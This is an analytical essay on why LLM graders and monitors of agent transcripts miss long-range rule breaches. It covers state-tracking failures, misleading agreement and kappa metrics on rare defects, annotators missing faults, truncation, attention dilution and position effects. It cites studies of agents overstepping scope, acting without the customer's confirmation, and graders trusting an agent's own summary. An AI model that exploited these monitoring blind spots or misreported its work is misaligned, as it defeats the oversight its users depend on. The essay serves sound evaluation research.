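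More training on ordinary strings improved results on sparse strings and worsened them on dense ones. Larger models were not consistently better. Randomly dropping half of the input representation during training cut errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100. Soft attention spreads more thinly as a string gets longer, so another change was a penalty that made attention concentrate on fewer positions. This cut errors by a factor of about 10, but the sharpened models sometimes concentrated on the wrong write. Fixed position signals helped most on dense strings. None of these changes reliably removed the errors, and the held-out set could not have ranked them, because almost every model already scored 100% on it.

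Later designs make fewer errors. TRA removes irrelevant positions before it measures distance, and it made no errors on any of the three sets. *PaTH Attention* (2025) makes the position signal depend on the content of the tokens in between. With only one layer, a RoPE model got 6.9% of held-out reads and 40.3% of sparse reads wrong, while the PaTH model's error rates were 0% and 0.0001%. In this experiment, the held-out score was enough to show that the RoPE model was faulty, but the model's error rate on sparse strings was about six times as high as the held-out rate.

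However, the name of a design is an unreliable guide to how it will perform. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that ALiBi, which lowers attention steadily with distance, almost solved both the sparse and the dense versions. Liu and colleagues had included ALiBi among the fixed position signals they tested and found no clear benefit on sparse strings. RoPE did better on dense strings in one of the two 2025 papers and on sparse strings in the other. Training details evidently matter, so anyone arguing that a grader is safe because of its architecture would need to test that particular grader.

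### How closely a grader's task resembles a flip-flop

When a user states a rule once and it applies much later, the rule has the same form as a written bit. In the library example, the ban on interface changes at step 3 is the write, the verdict on the renamed argument at step 88 requires a read, and most of the steps in between are ignores. If the user had lifted the ban at step 60, that would be a second write, and the grader would need to use it instead of the first.

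The resemblance is only partial. Liu and colleagues' models date from 2023, were tiny, and were trained from scratch on one synthetic language. A grader usually starts from a large model already trained on a wide range of text. Transcripts can also be easier to grade, because the agent may repeat the rule in its plan or reasoning, closer to where it matters.

In other respects grading is harder. A flip-flop string labels every write and read, whereas a grader must notice that a sentence at step 3 is a rule and later recognize that the rule applies to a tidy edit. Liu and colleagues suggested that similar failures inside large language models cause some of their factual errors, but said that testing this was far beyond the scope of their paper. The experiment shows that a model can have perfect held-out accuracy and still fail at long range, but it doesn't measure how often real graders fail.

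### Larger models, and models that reason in writing

Liu and colleagues ran a small test on pretrained models of up to 20 billion parameters. They rewrote the task as a story in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit, and asked for the final state of the light. Larger models did better, but every model's accuracy fell as the story got longer. Two years later, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing states, especially when they wrote out their reasoning. Previous-generation models often failed after a certain number of steps.

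The most informative follow-up is StateBench, a benchmark from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). It has four levels of difficulty, with up to 64,000 changes in a sequence:

- Variables keep the value they first receive.
- New values overwrite old ones, which is roughly a flip-flop with several variables.
- A variable changes by an amount added to its own current value, like a counter.
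- Variables swap values with each other.

Four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the first two levels. On counters and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance when inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The plain flip-flop is therefore no longer the main weakness of the strongest models, although good benchmark accuracy does not rule out rare errors of the kind Liu and colleagues looked for.

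A grader built on such a model may be able to handle a single ban that stays in force or is later lifted. A spending limit for the whole run is more like a counter, because the verdict depends on a running total. The median agent run, at about 74,400 tokens, is longer than the inputs on which these models failed. But StateBench sequences consist largely of updates, while a transcript may contain only a few that matter, so comparing token counts probably exaggerates the difficulty.

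Smaller models still struggle with overwriting. Two open models with 7 billion parameters reached only about 90% accuracy, which fell as sequences got longer. Pretrained models also did much worse when the same sequence of changes was written as spreadsheet edits than when it was in the format of the RULER benchmark. Passing a test in one format therefore doesn't show that a grader can follow the same changes in a command log. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also repeated the comparison between transformers and recurrent networks, using models of 275 million parameters trained on sequences of up to 256 changes. The transformers learned overwriting at those lengths but failed on much longer sequences, while models with recurrent layers still worked at 64,000 changes.

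One possible reason for the difficulty is that language models may not keep a running record. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than updating a record of the world's state as they processed the text.

Written reasoning can supply the missing record, because a grader that restates the current rules after every step replaces one dependency over 85 steps with 85 short ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some tasks, transformers trained to write intermediate steps can handle longer problems than those they trained on. Liu and colleagues did not test written reasoning themselves, but they accepted earlier evidence that it helps and warned that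 the same errors could still occur within a single step.

Small errors at each step also accumulate. If a grader copies its list of rules correctly 99.9% of the time, the list has about a 92% chance of surviving 85 copies intact. Experiments give some reason to worry about this. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), accuracy on simple, repetitive tasks dropped sharply, typically at lengths between 10 and 300 items, far below the models' context limits. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) found that a 0.5-billion-parameter model performed better on longer sequences when it carried its reasoning forward in a recurrent internal state than when it wrote the reasoning out.

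The grader must also read its own notes correctly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) describes models that followed a long procedure and then misreported a value they had just computed. The correct value was still in the context, but the models often gave a more recent one.

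## What agreement with human labels measures and misses

A program can check whether a flip-flop model returned the right bit, but for most agent transcripts, somebody has to decide whether the agent followed the user's rules or described its work honestly. Testers therefore compare a grader's verdicts with human ones. People also disagree with each other, so if a grader matches one annotator about as often as a second annotator does, it seems fair to use the grader in place of the second.

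The practice dates largely from 2023, when Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' answers. *SIT-Eval* (2026) recounts that GPT-4 aligned well with those preferences but favoured long answers and answers it had written itself.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. It holds out each annotator in turn and tests whether the LLM agrees with the others about as well as that person does. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, extended it to datasets in which different people label different items. They draw a panel of human labels for each item, for example three, and compute the panel's chance-corrected agreement, R_h. Then they replace one label per item with the LLM's and compute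 the agreement again, R_m. The LLM passes if they can conclude, at the 5% significance level, that

R_m + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > R_h

The replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10% of its original amount. This limit changes with the size of the panel. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Because many judges fail, a pass is real evidence that a judge tracks what the annotators have in common.

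Benchmark builders often make the same argument less formally. *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, reports that its judge agreed with human labels 82.6% of the time, while humans agreed with each other 79.3% of the time, and calls the judge "statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator". *AlphaDiana* (2026), which uses agent transcripts labelled for types of error, reports 88.0% agreement between judge and human and 86.8% between humans, with kappas of 0.54 and 0.47 respectively. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for long planning tasks, the judge matched the human consensus on 202 of 210 transcripts (96.2%). That figure excludes six transcripts on which the two annotators disagreed, but counting all six against the judge would only lower it to 93.5%.

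A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply because it makes fewer mistakes. In *MSI-Bench*, annotators agreed with each other 79.3% of the time and with the judge 82.6% of the time. If everyone's errors are independent and equally likely on good and bad responses, each annotator is right about 88% of the time and the judge about 93%. But these accuracy estimates are averages over that mix of cases, and they depend heavily on the errors being independent.

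### The mix of cases

Suppose that 95% of the labelled transcripts are short and the judge matches the human label on 92% of them. The other 5% are long, and there it matches the label half the time, as a coin would. Overall agreement is

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 50% = 89.9%

If people agree with each other on 90% of transcripts, long or short, this judge looks like one more annotator and would stay well within the margin that Omar and colleagues allow. In a panel of three, two of the three pairs of labels include the judge's. If the judge passes about the same share of transcripts as the humans do, average disagreement rises from 10% to about 10.07%, a relative increase of less than 1%.

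Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for their test. But a sample of 100 from this mix would contain only about five long transcripts, too few to show that the judge did no better than chance on them.

A single agreement score can hide large differences between kinds of case. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on 225 transcripts from industrial workflows, looking for hallucinations, meaning content the agent had made up. Kappa was moderate to substantial for procedural, scope and factual hallucinations, but only slight for referential and logical ones.

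Some studies average scores before comparing them, which hides even more errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on the overall value of each metric, not conversation by conversation. It describes the resulting agreement as an upper bound, since errors in opposite directions on different conversations can cancel out. Even in this comparison, the judges recorded far fewer safety events than the human raters.

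### Rare defects

Safety events and many other serious defects are uncommon in most samples. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 transcripts are defective and, for now, that the human labels are correct. A judge finds 6 of the 30 defects and raises 10 false alarms. It judges 966 transcripts correctly, so its agreement is 96.6%, but its recall is 20%. The table compares it with a judge that passes everything and with one that finds far more defects but raises more false alarms.

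| Defects found (of 30) | False alarms (of 970) | Agreement | Kappa | Recall | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 97.0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 96.6% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.19 |
| 27 | 48 | 94.9% | 0.49 | 90% | 0.85 |

Ranking the three judges by raw agreement puts the one that flags nothing first and the one that finds 90% of the defects last, which is the wrong order for anyone who wants to find defects.

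Kappa ranks the judges correctly. For the judge with six finds, chance agreement is 0.016 × 0.030 + 0.984 × 0.970 = 0.955, because the judge and the humans both pass almost everything. Kappa is the share of the remaining 0.045 that the judge achieves, which is about a quarter. But kappa also depends on how common defects are. The judge with 90% recall has a kappa of 0.49 here, but it would have a kappa of 0.85 on a test set in which half the transcripts were defective, with the same recall and false-alarm rate.

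Raw and corrected agreement can also differ widely on ordinary chatbot comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) re-examined 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions from Zheng et al. (2023). Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, and 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file reading, but −0.01 on damage to the agent's environment and −0.02 on resource exhaustion. The paper attributes such values largely to rarity, since chance agreement is close to 1 when violations are sparse and a few disagreements then push kappa below zero. The arithmetic is right, but the judge probably still missed every violation that the humans marked in those two categories. With two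 possible labels, kappa is negative only if the judge and the human flag the same case less often than chance predicts. When violations are very rare, chance predicts less than one shared flag, so a negative kappa means they never flagged the same case.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that kappa is the wrong measure for choosing a judge, because it measures how consistently two labellers behave, while the tester wants to know how often the judge is right. When the right answers are known, there is also no need to correct for chance. The last column of the table shows one alternative, Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags carry no information, and it doesn't change just because defects become rarer.

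Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, used Youden's J to check a set of judges that had been in production at Meta for more than a year, assessing conversations between businesses' agents and their customers. Every metric for the individual judges looked acceptable, but when auditors first compared the system's output with their own labels on live traffic, J was −0.022 for failures due to the agent's own limitations, which is no better than chance. J rose to 0.55 over three further audits, and human reviewers working with the judges' help reached 0.61. Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals. They also changed the guidelines, judges and reviewer training over the same period, so it isn't clear which change helped.

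### The ordering agent

*Catching One in Five* examines how many real defects got past the automated checks on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart, and should place an order only after the customer confirms it. An automated driver generated test conversations of five to nine user turns in English and Mandarin. An LLM judge marked each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could also note a suspected bug. A separate release gate gave the operational verdict.

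Human reviewers read every turn and tool call. In the first batch, they confirmed nine patterns of faults that recurred across conversations. The automated system had captured two of them, a recall of 22% with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%. In a second batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate passed every conversation, so its recall was zero, with an upper limit of about 14%. Judging by the conversation numbers, the first batch is part of the second, so the two results aren't independent. Some other part of the system must have captured the two patterns, because the gate failed none of the conversations.

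Recall appeared to fall as a defect spread over more of the conversation:

| Defect | Text needed to recognise it | How often the judge catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic, or a reply in the wrong language | One turn | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One turn, checked against the cart | Low |
| Item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
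| Agent loses track of which proposal the customer is confirming | The whole session | Almost never |

In one conversation of the last kind, a customer asks for the price of a flat white, then how much caffeine it has and whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally tells the agent to confirm the order it proposed three turns earlier. A judge that scores only the latest reply can't check whether the agent confirmed the right order. *Catching One in Five* rates these classes in words, without counts, so the trend is weaker evidence than the two recall figures.

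Much of the failure came from the gate and the scoring form, not from what the judge could detect. The gate did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. It passed all 220 conversations in one set, although the judge had written suspected-bug notes on 125 of them. A keyword search classified 114 of those 125 as problems with the cart or with confirming an order. In 113 of the 114, the judge gave the low mark for brand voice because its form had no better category. Across the whole study, half of the 30 patterns that reviewers confirmed were in areas the form had no category for, such as keeping track of the cart.

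The notes suggest that the judge detected many defects that the gate ignored, but they don't establish the judge's recall. That analysis used only the judge's logged output, without human labels, so some notes may be false alarms, and the number of defects the judge missed is unknown. The proposed remedy is to add the missing categories, connect them to the gate, and give the judge the changes to the cart and other records between turns. *Catching One in Five* predicts that new categories alone would recover few of the defects that span several turns, but does not test this.

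The study covers one company's agent and one judge, with small counts. The main figure of zero out of 23 depends on a single analyst. The test driver favoured scenarios with defects that span several turns, so recall on real customers' conversations would probably be higher. A dependency across three turns is also much shorter than the 85 steps in the library example. The study is good evidence that a system can include an LLM judge and still miss most real defects, but it doesn't estimate how often a good judge would miss a breach in a long agent run.

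It also shows a weakness in agreement testing. Suppose the company had validated the judge by asking people to fill in the same three-part form. When an agent mishandled a confirmation, the annotators would have had no category for it either. They might have marked brand voice, as the judge did, or passed the conversation. Either way, comparing their labels with the judge's would not have revealed the missing category.

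*Catching One in Five* builds on earlier findings of low recall. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) tested 12 models at finding errors in single responses. The stronger models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, were more often right when they reported an error, but they missed more errors. A 2025 paper by Jain and colleagues, as *Catching One in Five* summarises it, found true-negative rates below 25%, meaning that judges rejected fewer than a quarter of the bad outputs. It also noted that accuracy was inflated because bad outputs were the minority. Both papers used single responses, so long inputs cannot explain the low recall they found. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 judges with expert labels on more than 1,300 transcripts of whole web-agent runs, and no judge was best everywhere.

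Low recall isn't inevitable, however. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the permitted scope of an assignment. Five people labelled each of 100 transcripts, and the benchmark's judge agreed with them on 67 of the 68 where they were unanimous. An expert then reviewed 100 long transcripts, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, without knowing its verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flagged transcripts and found no violation in the passed ones, so measured recall was 36 out of 36.

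That result is better than any in the ordering-agent study, but it is less exact than it looks. The expert found no violations in 50 passed transcripts, which still leaves a 95% interval of up to about 7% for the share that contain one. The published specificity of 90.5% implies that the judge flagged only about 27% of transcripts in the sampled population. If 7% of passed transcripts contained a violation, recall would fall to about 79%, because passed transcripts are so much more common than flagged ones. The expert's reading is also the only evidence that the passed transcripts had no violations.

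### Defects that the annotators miss too

Careful readers also miss defects. For *Catching One in Five*, two annotators labelled 80 of the ordering conversations independently and without seeing the judge's output. They agreed on 72, or 90%, with a kappa of 0.61. One flagged 15 conversations as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were genuine defects that one annotator had missed. If the eight shared flags were also genuine, the less thorough annotator found at most 9 of 15 real defects.

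The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many defective conversations both annotators missed. If they miss defects independently, the total number of defective conversations is about 15 × 9 / 8 ≈ 17. Together they flagged 16, so only about one escaped them both. But independence is doubtful, because some defects are hard for everyone to spot. A breach at step 88 of a rule from step 3 may well be one of them. Annotators tend to miss the same hard defects, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate that the *MSI-Bench* judge was better than a single annotator relied on the same assumption of independence.

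A judge that misses the same defects as the annotators gets a higher agreement score than one that finds them, so choosing a judge by agreement can select the worse one. Suppose 20 of 100 long transcripts each contain a breach. Eight breaches are visible near the end, and 12 require comparison with an early instruction. The annotators find only the eight. A judge that finds the same eight has 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, but its true recall is 40%. A judge that finds all 20 has 88% agreement and a kappa of 0.52, because its 12 extra finds are counted as false alarms.

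Agreement among human raters can also fall while the quality of their labels improves, as Luo and Gao point out, when raters who used to pass nearly everything start to find defects. If two raters each find a random 60% of the 30 defects among 1,000 transcripts and raise no false alarms, they agree on about 98.6% of transcripts, compared with 100% if neither finds anything. Luo and Gao also report human recall, measured against their auditors. On one product, reviewers were finding 24% of the cases in which the business had failed to supply necessary information, and an investigation raised this to 81%. The low figure isn't typical, because it comes from a period when monitoring had already signalled a problem, but at that time agreement with those reviewers would have been a poor guide to a judge's quality.

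There is less evidence on how accurately humans judge long agent logs. Wang and colleagues had two annotators choose the better transcript in a sample of pairs from their benchmark. Kappa was 0.86 for safety refusals and 0.81 for tasks where the available tools didn't help, which tend to be short. It was 0.75 for recovery from errors and 0.71 for complex planning, which both involve longer interactions. Length may explain part of the difference, but the quality of a plan is also more debatable than a refusal, and each figure comes from only 51 to 80 pairs. The researchers had also discarded the most ambiguous pairs before the annotators began. The benchmark's labels come mainly from a panel of three LLM judges, so a grader's score on it largely measures agreement with other models.

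People disagree much more when they have to say where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science graduate students searched failed runs, which averaged 156 steps, for the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. They agreed on which part of the agent system was responsible 66.1% of the time.

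Other studies of this task found similar but mostly milder difficulties. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced annotators reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 on the step before they discussed their answers. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) dropped 24 of 110 long coding transcripts because no two of its three annotators chose the same step, and reports a kappa of 0.67 on the remaining 86. That kappa, and any test of a judge on those 86, therefore excludes the transcripts on which all three annotators chose different steps.

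These results need careful interpretation because the annotators knew that each run had failed. Two people can disagree about where a failure began and still agree that it happened. Sometimes more than one answer is defensible. *DoVer* (2025) relabelled part of an earlier dataset and found that some agents had made several separate attempts, each with its own decisive error. Still, a grader in the library example has to connect the breach to the original rule, which is more like tracing a fault than recognising a bad answer. If readers who know that a run failed trace the fault to such different places, some readers who haven't been told would probably miss the connection.

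People also tend to check an agent's final result without reading the record of how it got there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a study in which participants supervised agents that operate a computer. On the hardest of three tasks, ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong result. Many participants looked mainly at the final output, or investigated only when something seemed unlikely. One read in the log that the agent had added three items to a cart, and believed it. A judge that relies on an agent's closing summary makes the same mistake, so its verdict would agree with the human label.

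Time is one reason for such shortcuts. The three annotators of *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) each spent 23 to 31 hours on 184 logs that averaged only about 22 steps, and they were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) calls it impractical to read every transcript in a large dataset. It recommends reading some in full but also suggests examining only the start and end of others. This is reasonable for exploration, but reference labels produced this way would miss an edit at step 88 of 120.

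Annotators can also save time by having a model read the transcripts first. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), whose failed runs average about 65,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested regions that might contain errors, and one annotator checked each case. The annotators could move or reject any suggestion, and the researchers deliberately chose a model that was not among the auditors they were testing. But an annotator who starts from a list of suspicious regions is less likely to find a fault outside them, and different language models may miss the same kinds of fault. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators finalised labels that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted and reached kappas between 0.78 and 0.94, though some of that agreement may come from the shared draft.

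In *Counsel*, annotators reviewed only transcripts in which at least one of three judges had flagged an error. This saves much of the reading, and the labels show how often a flag is justified. But annotators never saw a transcript if all three judges missed a breach and flagged nothing else in it, so the labels cannot measure recall.

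## What a long transcript does inside a grader

A change to a grader can ruin its verdicts on long transcripts without changing its scores on short ones, because only long inputs strain some parts of a grader. Suppose the transcript in the library example has the median length of 74,400 tokens and its 120 steps are equally long. The ban on interface changes at step 3 is then about 1,900 tokens in, and the renamed argument at step 88 about 54,600. To fail the run, the grader must receive both passages, connect them, carry the result to the point where it produces a score, and give a verdict that matches that result.

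### Before the model reads anything

Software often shortens long transcripts before they reach the grader. A 32,000-token limit doesn't affect 500-token answers, so a held-out set of them gives the same score with or without it. On this transcript, the limit removes 57% of the text. Keeping the last 32,000 tokens removes the ban but leaves the breach, and keeping the first 32,000 does the opposite. Keeping 16,000 from each end also removes the breach, because the final part starts at token 58,400, after the breach.

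A summary could keep both the passage with the ban and the one with the rename, but the model writing it has to select what to keep before anyone has judged the run. If the model can't see the ban when it reads the rename, the rename looks like routine work, and the summary may well omit it. If each passage independently had a 90% chance of being kept, 81% of summaries would keep both.

Missing input is the easiest of these failures to detect. Mohammadi measures paired discrimination, which is a judge's flag rate on faulty copies of runs minus its flag rate on the clean originals. It is zero whenever the fault never reaches the judge's input, however high the recall appears. Mohammadi recommends reporting it separately for faults that reach the input and faults that don't. Testers could also separate out faults in passages lost to truncation.

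Pairwise judging puts two transcripts in one prompt. Two transcripts of median length total 148,800 tokens, so a model with a 128,000-token window can read either one but not both. The second transcript's early instructions also fall near the middle of the prompt instead of the beginning.

Comparing transcripts can also make a grader favour longer ones. *BabelJudge* (2026) proposes testing for this bias by padding a correct transcript with extra steps and counting how often the grader prefers the longer version. It tests other faults the same way, for example by cutting a transcript off at its midpoint. Because the tester introduces the faults, they know which version is better without human labels.

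### One relevant token among many

Once both passages are in the context, the model has to connect them through attention. In each attention head, it scores every available token for relevance to the current one, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token with score sᵢ gets the weight

e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sₖ)

where the sum runs over all n tokens. Suppose that one relevant token scores s + Δ and the other n − 1 tokens all score s. Dividing the top and bottom by e^s gives the relevant token's weight:

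weight = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

With a fixed advantage Δ, the weight falls as the input grows:

| Tokens (n) | Weight if Δ = 10 | Weight if Δ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

This is attention dilution. A test on 1,000-token inputs would hardly distinguish the two heads in the table, although they behave very differently at 100,000 tokens. Training on short inputs also does little to raise Δ from 10 to 15. To keep the weight at one half, Δ must equal ln(n − 1), which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement.

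Real inputs can be easier or harder than this calculation suggests. If the ban takes up 15 tokens, each with an advantage of 10, their combined weight at 100,000 tokens is 0.77 instead of 0.18. But irrelevant tokens don't all score the same, and a longer input contains more irrelevant tokens that score highly by chance. If the irrelevant tokens' scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the weight of a single relevant token at 100,000 tokens drops from 0.18 to about 0.03.

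*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) analyses a model in which tokens point in random directions, so more of them fall close to an attention head's query as the context grows. To stay focused on a few tokens, the head must multiply its scores by a factor that grows as n^(2/(d − 1)) rather than as log n, where n is the context length and d is the number of dimensions. This factor grows quickly with context length when d is small and slowly when d is large.

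An instruction can also receive a smaller share of attention as the input grows, even if no other token draws much attention. *LaPA²* (2025) considers a prefix of fixed length when attention scores have the same distribution at every position. The prefix's expected share of attention then equals its share of the tokens. A 200-token instruction would get 10% of the attention in a 2,000-token input and 0.27% in a 74,400-token one. Trained models do not treat all positions alike, so these figures are a baseline, not a prediction.

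### Dilution in a trained model, and what counters it

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution in a 0.6-billion-parameter model they trained to find the relevant document among many in its context. With 500 documents, or about 45,000 tokens, the right document supplied 0.91 of the output of an attention layer near the point where the model's answer becomes fixed. With 10,000 documents, or roughly a million tokens, its share was 0.01. The total size of the output shrank by only about 36%, so material from irrelevant documents had replaced the right document's contribution. The model's success rate fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

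Part of that fall comes from the task, because more documents mean more plausible wrong answers. A conventional retriever compares the query with each document separately, so it has no attention to dilute across documents, yet it fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same collections. Gemini-3-flash, without training for the task, fell by a similar amount, from 95.0% to 16.2%, so its decline is weak evidence that its attention was diluted.

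The better evidence is that changing the attention restored most of the loss. Gollapudi and colleagues tried Scalable-Softmax, a method that Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, had proposed. It multiplies every score by s·log n, where s is a tuned or learned number. In the simple calculation above, the relevant token's weight becomes approximately

1 / (1 + n^(1 − sΔ))

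which no longer fades with length if sΔ is greater than 1. With this change, success at 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to about 17%. On another set of questions it rose from 0.5% to 56.8%. Restricting later layers to the 256 most promising documents brought the model close to the conventional retriever on both sets. These are small models that had trained on only 256 documents at a time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large grader.

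Several kinds of model already contain some countermeasure:

- YaRN, a common method for extending the context window, adjusts the sharpness of attention according to the length. *TabICLv2* (2026) points out that its scaling is fixed, and describes newer methods that learn the scaling or adapt it to the content.
- OpenAI's open model gpt-oss has a learned sink, an extra slot that absorbs attention when nothing is relevant. In the experiments by Gollapudi and colleagues, a sink raised success at 10,000 documents only from 0.2% to 2.5%, because it can't restore weight to the right document.
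- *AdaRoPE* (2026) scales each head separately, on the grounds that heads have different jobs and a single factor can't suit them all.

It is still unclear whether the newest designs solve the problem. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) examines Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model, and argues that the model's advertised improvements are separate claims that must be measured separately. The paper also describes dilution across a network's layers, where the contribution of early layers shrinks as later layers add to the running total. A long context window therefore doesn't establish that a grader can focus on one sentence in it.

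There is a little direct evidence from graders. In *LONGRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) inspected attention in reward models on long inputs and found that it failed to link the response under review to the critical parts of the context. They attribute this mainly to training that rewards general qualities such as helpfulness and safety but neglects whether a response fits its context. Such a model might never have learned a large Δ for the relevant passage. This fault is different from dilution and needs different training data.

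### Start, middle and end

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report the best-known position effect in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest in between. Changing its position could lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by more than 20%, and in the worst cases the model did worse than with no passages at all. When an input fitted in the context windows of both the standard and longer-context versions of a model, the longer-context version was no better at using it.

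That result concerns models from 2023, and later work supports only a narrower version of it. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), three sizes of the open model Qwen3 still show the U-shape when they retrieve answers from passages. Increasing attention to the middle passages raised accuracy there, and with careful tuning it flattened the curve. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reports the same drop in accuracy at middle positions in small open models, including Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and removes it with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Accuracy at the middle positions rose by up to 18 points in Vicuna-7B, and accuracy at the worst position rose in all 12 comparisons across six models.

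Tests with instructions, which are closer to the library example, have found no clear dip. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) gave models lists of up to ten instructions and found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and whether the model followed it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed a rule at five positions in the files that coding agents read for standing instructions. It did not detect a U-shape, but its data were compatible with a small one. Neither experiment tested a grader, which has to find both a rule and a violation of it.

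If the U-shape did apply to the library example, the ban, which is near the start, would be easier for a grader to use than the breach, which comes 73% of the way through. The grader could then find the rule but miss the breach, and pass the run. In a pairwise prompt, the ban in the second transcript would also be in the middle.

Whether training can remove the effect depends partly on its cause. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives a U-shape for transformers before any training. In this account, the start of the input has many routes to the output, the last token has a direct one, and the middle has very little influence. Untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 models showed the predicted shape, with or without a position signal. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025) attributes the curve to training. Training on tasks that required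 recall over long spans produced an advantage for the start, training on tasks weighted towards recent text produced one for the end, and training on both produced the U-shape.

The two accounts are compatible, since a network can start with a bias that training then strengthens or weakens. The success of self-distillation suggests that the bias isn't permanent. A grader's training data therefore matters. If the grades in most training examples depend on the last few hundred tokens, a preference for recent text may not hurt the grader's performance on a held-out set of similar examples.

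Prompt layout may help, but the evidence is mixed. When Liu, Lin and colleagues put the question both before and after the data, models became almost perfect at looking up a value by its key, but their performance at answering questions from passages changed little. By analogy, repeating the grading criteria after a transcript is easy to try but may not help.

### A score read from the last token

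Because a reward model's score usually comes from the last token's internal state, anything that affects the score must be present there. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, studied how much the final state can respond to a change in an earlier token. If vᵢ is the initial representation of token i and yₙ is the final state, their bound has the form

‖∂yₙ / ∂vᵢ‖ ≤ C × Σ over paths from i to n of (product of the weights along the path)

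where C is a constant. A path visits one position per layer and never goes backwards. Each weight combines attention with the residual connection, which carries a position's own content forward. When many tokens have to share the limited influence on one final state, it can lose sensitivity to some of them. Barbero and colleagues call this over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks.

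To simplify, the derivation treats the attention weights as independent of the input and replaces layer normalisation with constants. It also gives only an upper bound on how much the final state responds to small changes in a token. A small bound shows that the state barely responds, but a large one doesn't show that the model uses the token well.

The bound doesn't imply that older text is always at a disadvantage. With two layers, the ban in the library example has about 72,500 paths to the last token, while the last token has only one path to itself. If attention were perfectly even and there were no residual connections, the total weight of the two-layer paths from token i would be about ln(n/i)/n, which is 0.00005 for the ban and 0.000004 for the breach. The early ban would therefore have about 12 times the weight of the later breach. In a 500-token input with the same proportions,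 both weights would be about 150 times as large.

Trained attention is very uneven, so a model can give either passage much more weight than this. Barbero and colleagues did find a pattern in Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model, that fits their argument. It could return a zero at the start of a long string of ones more easily than a zero at the end, where it began to fail when the string reached about 300 digits. A hint to check carefully helped considerably.

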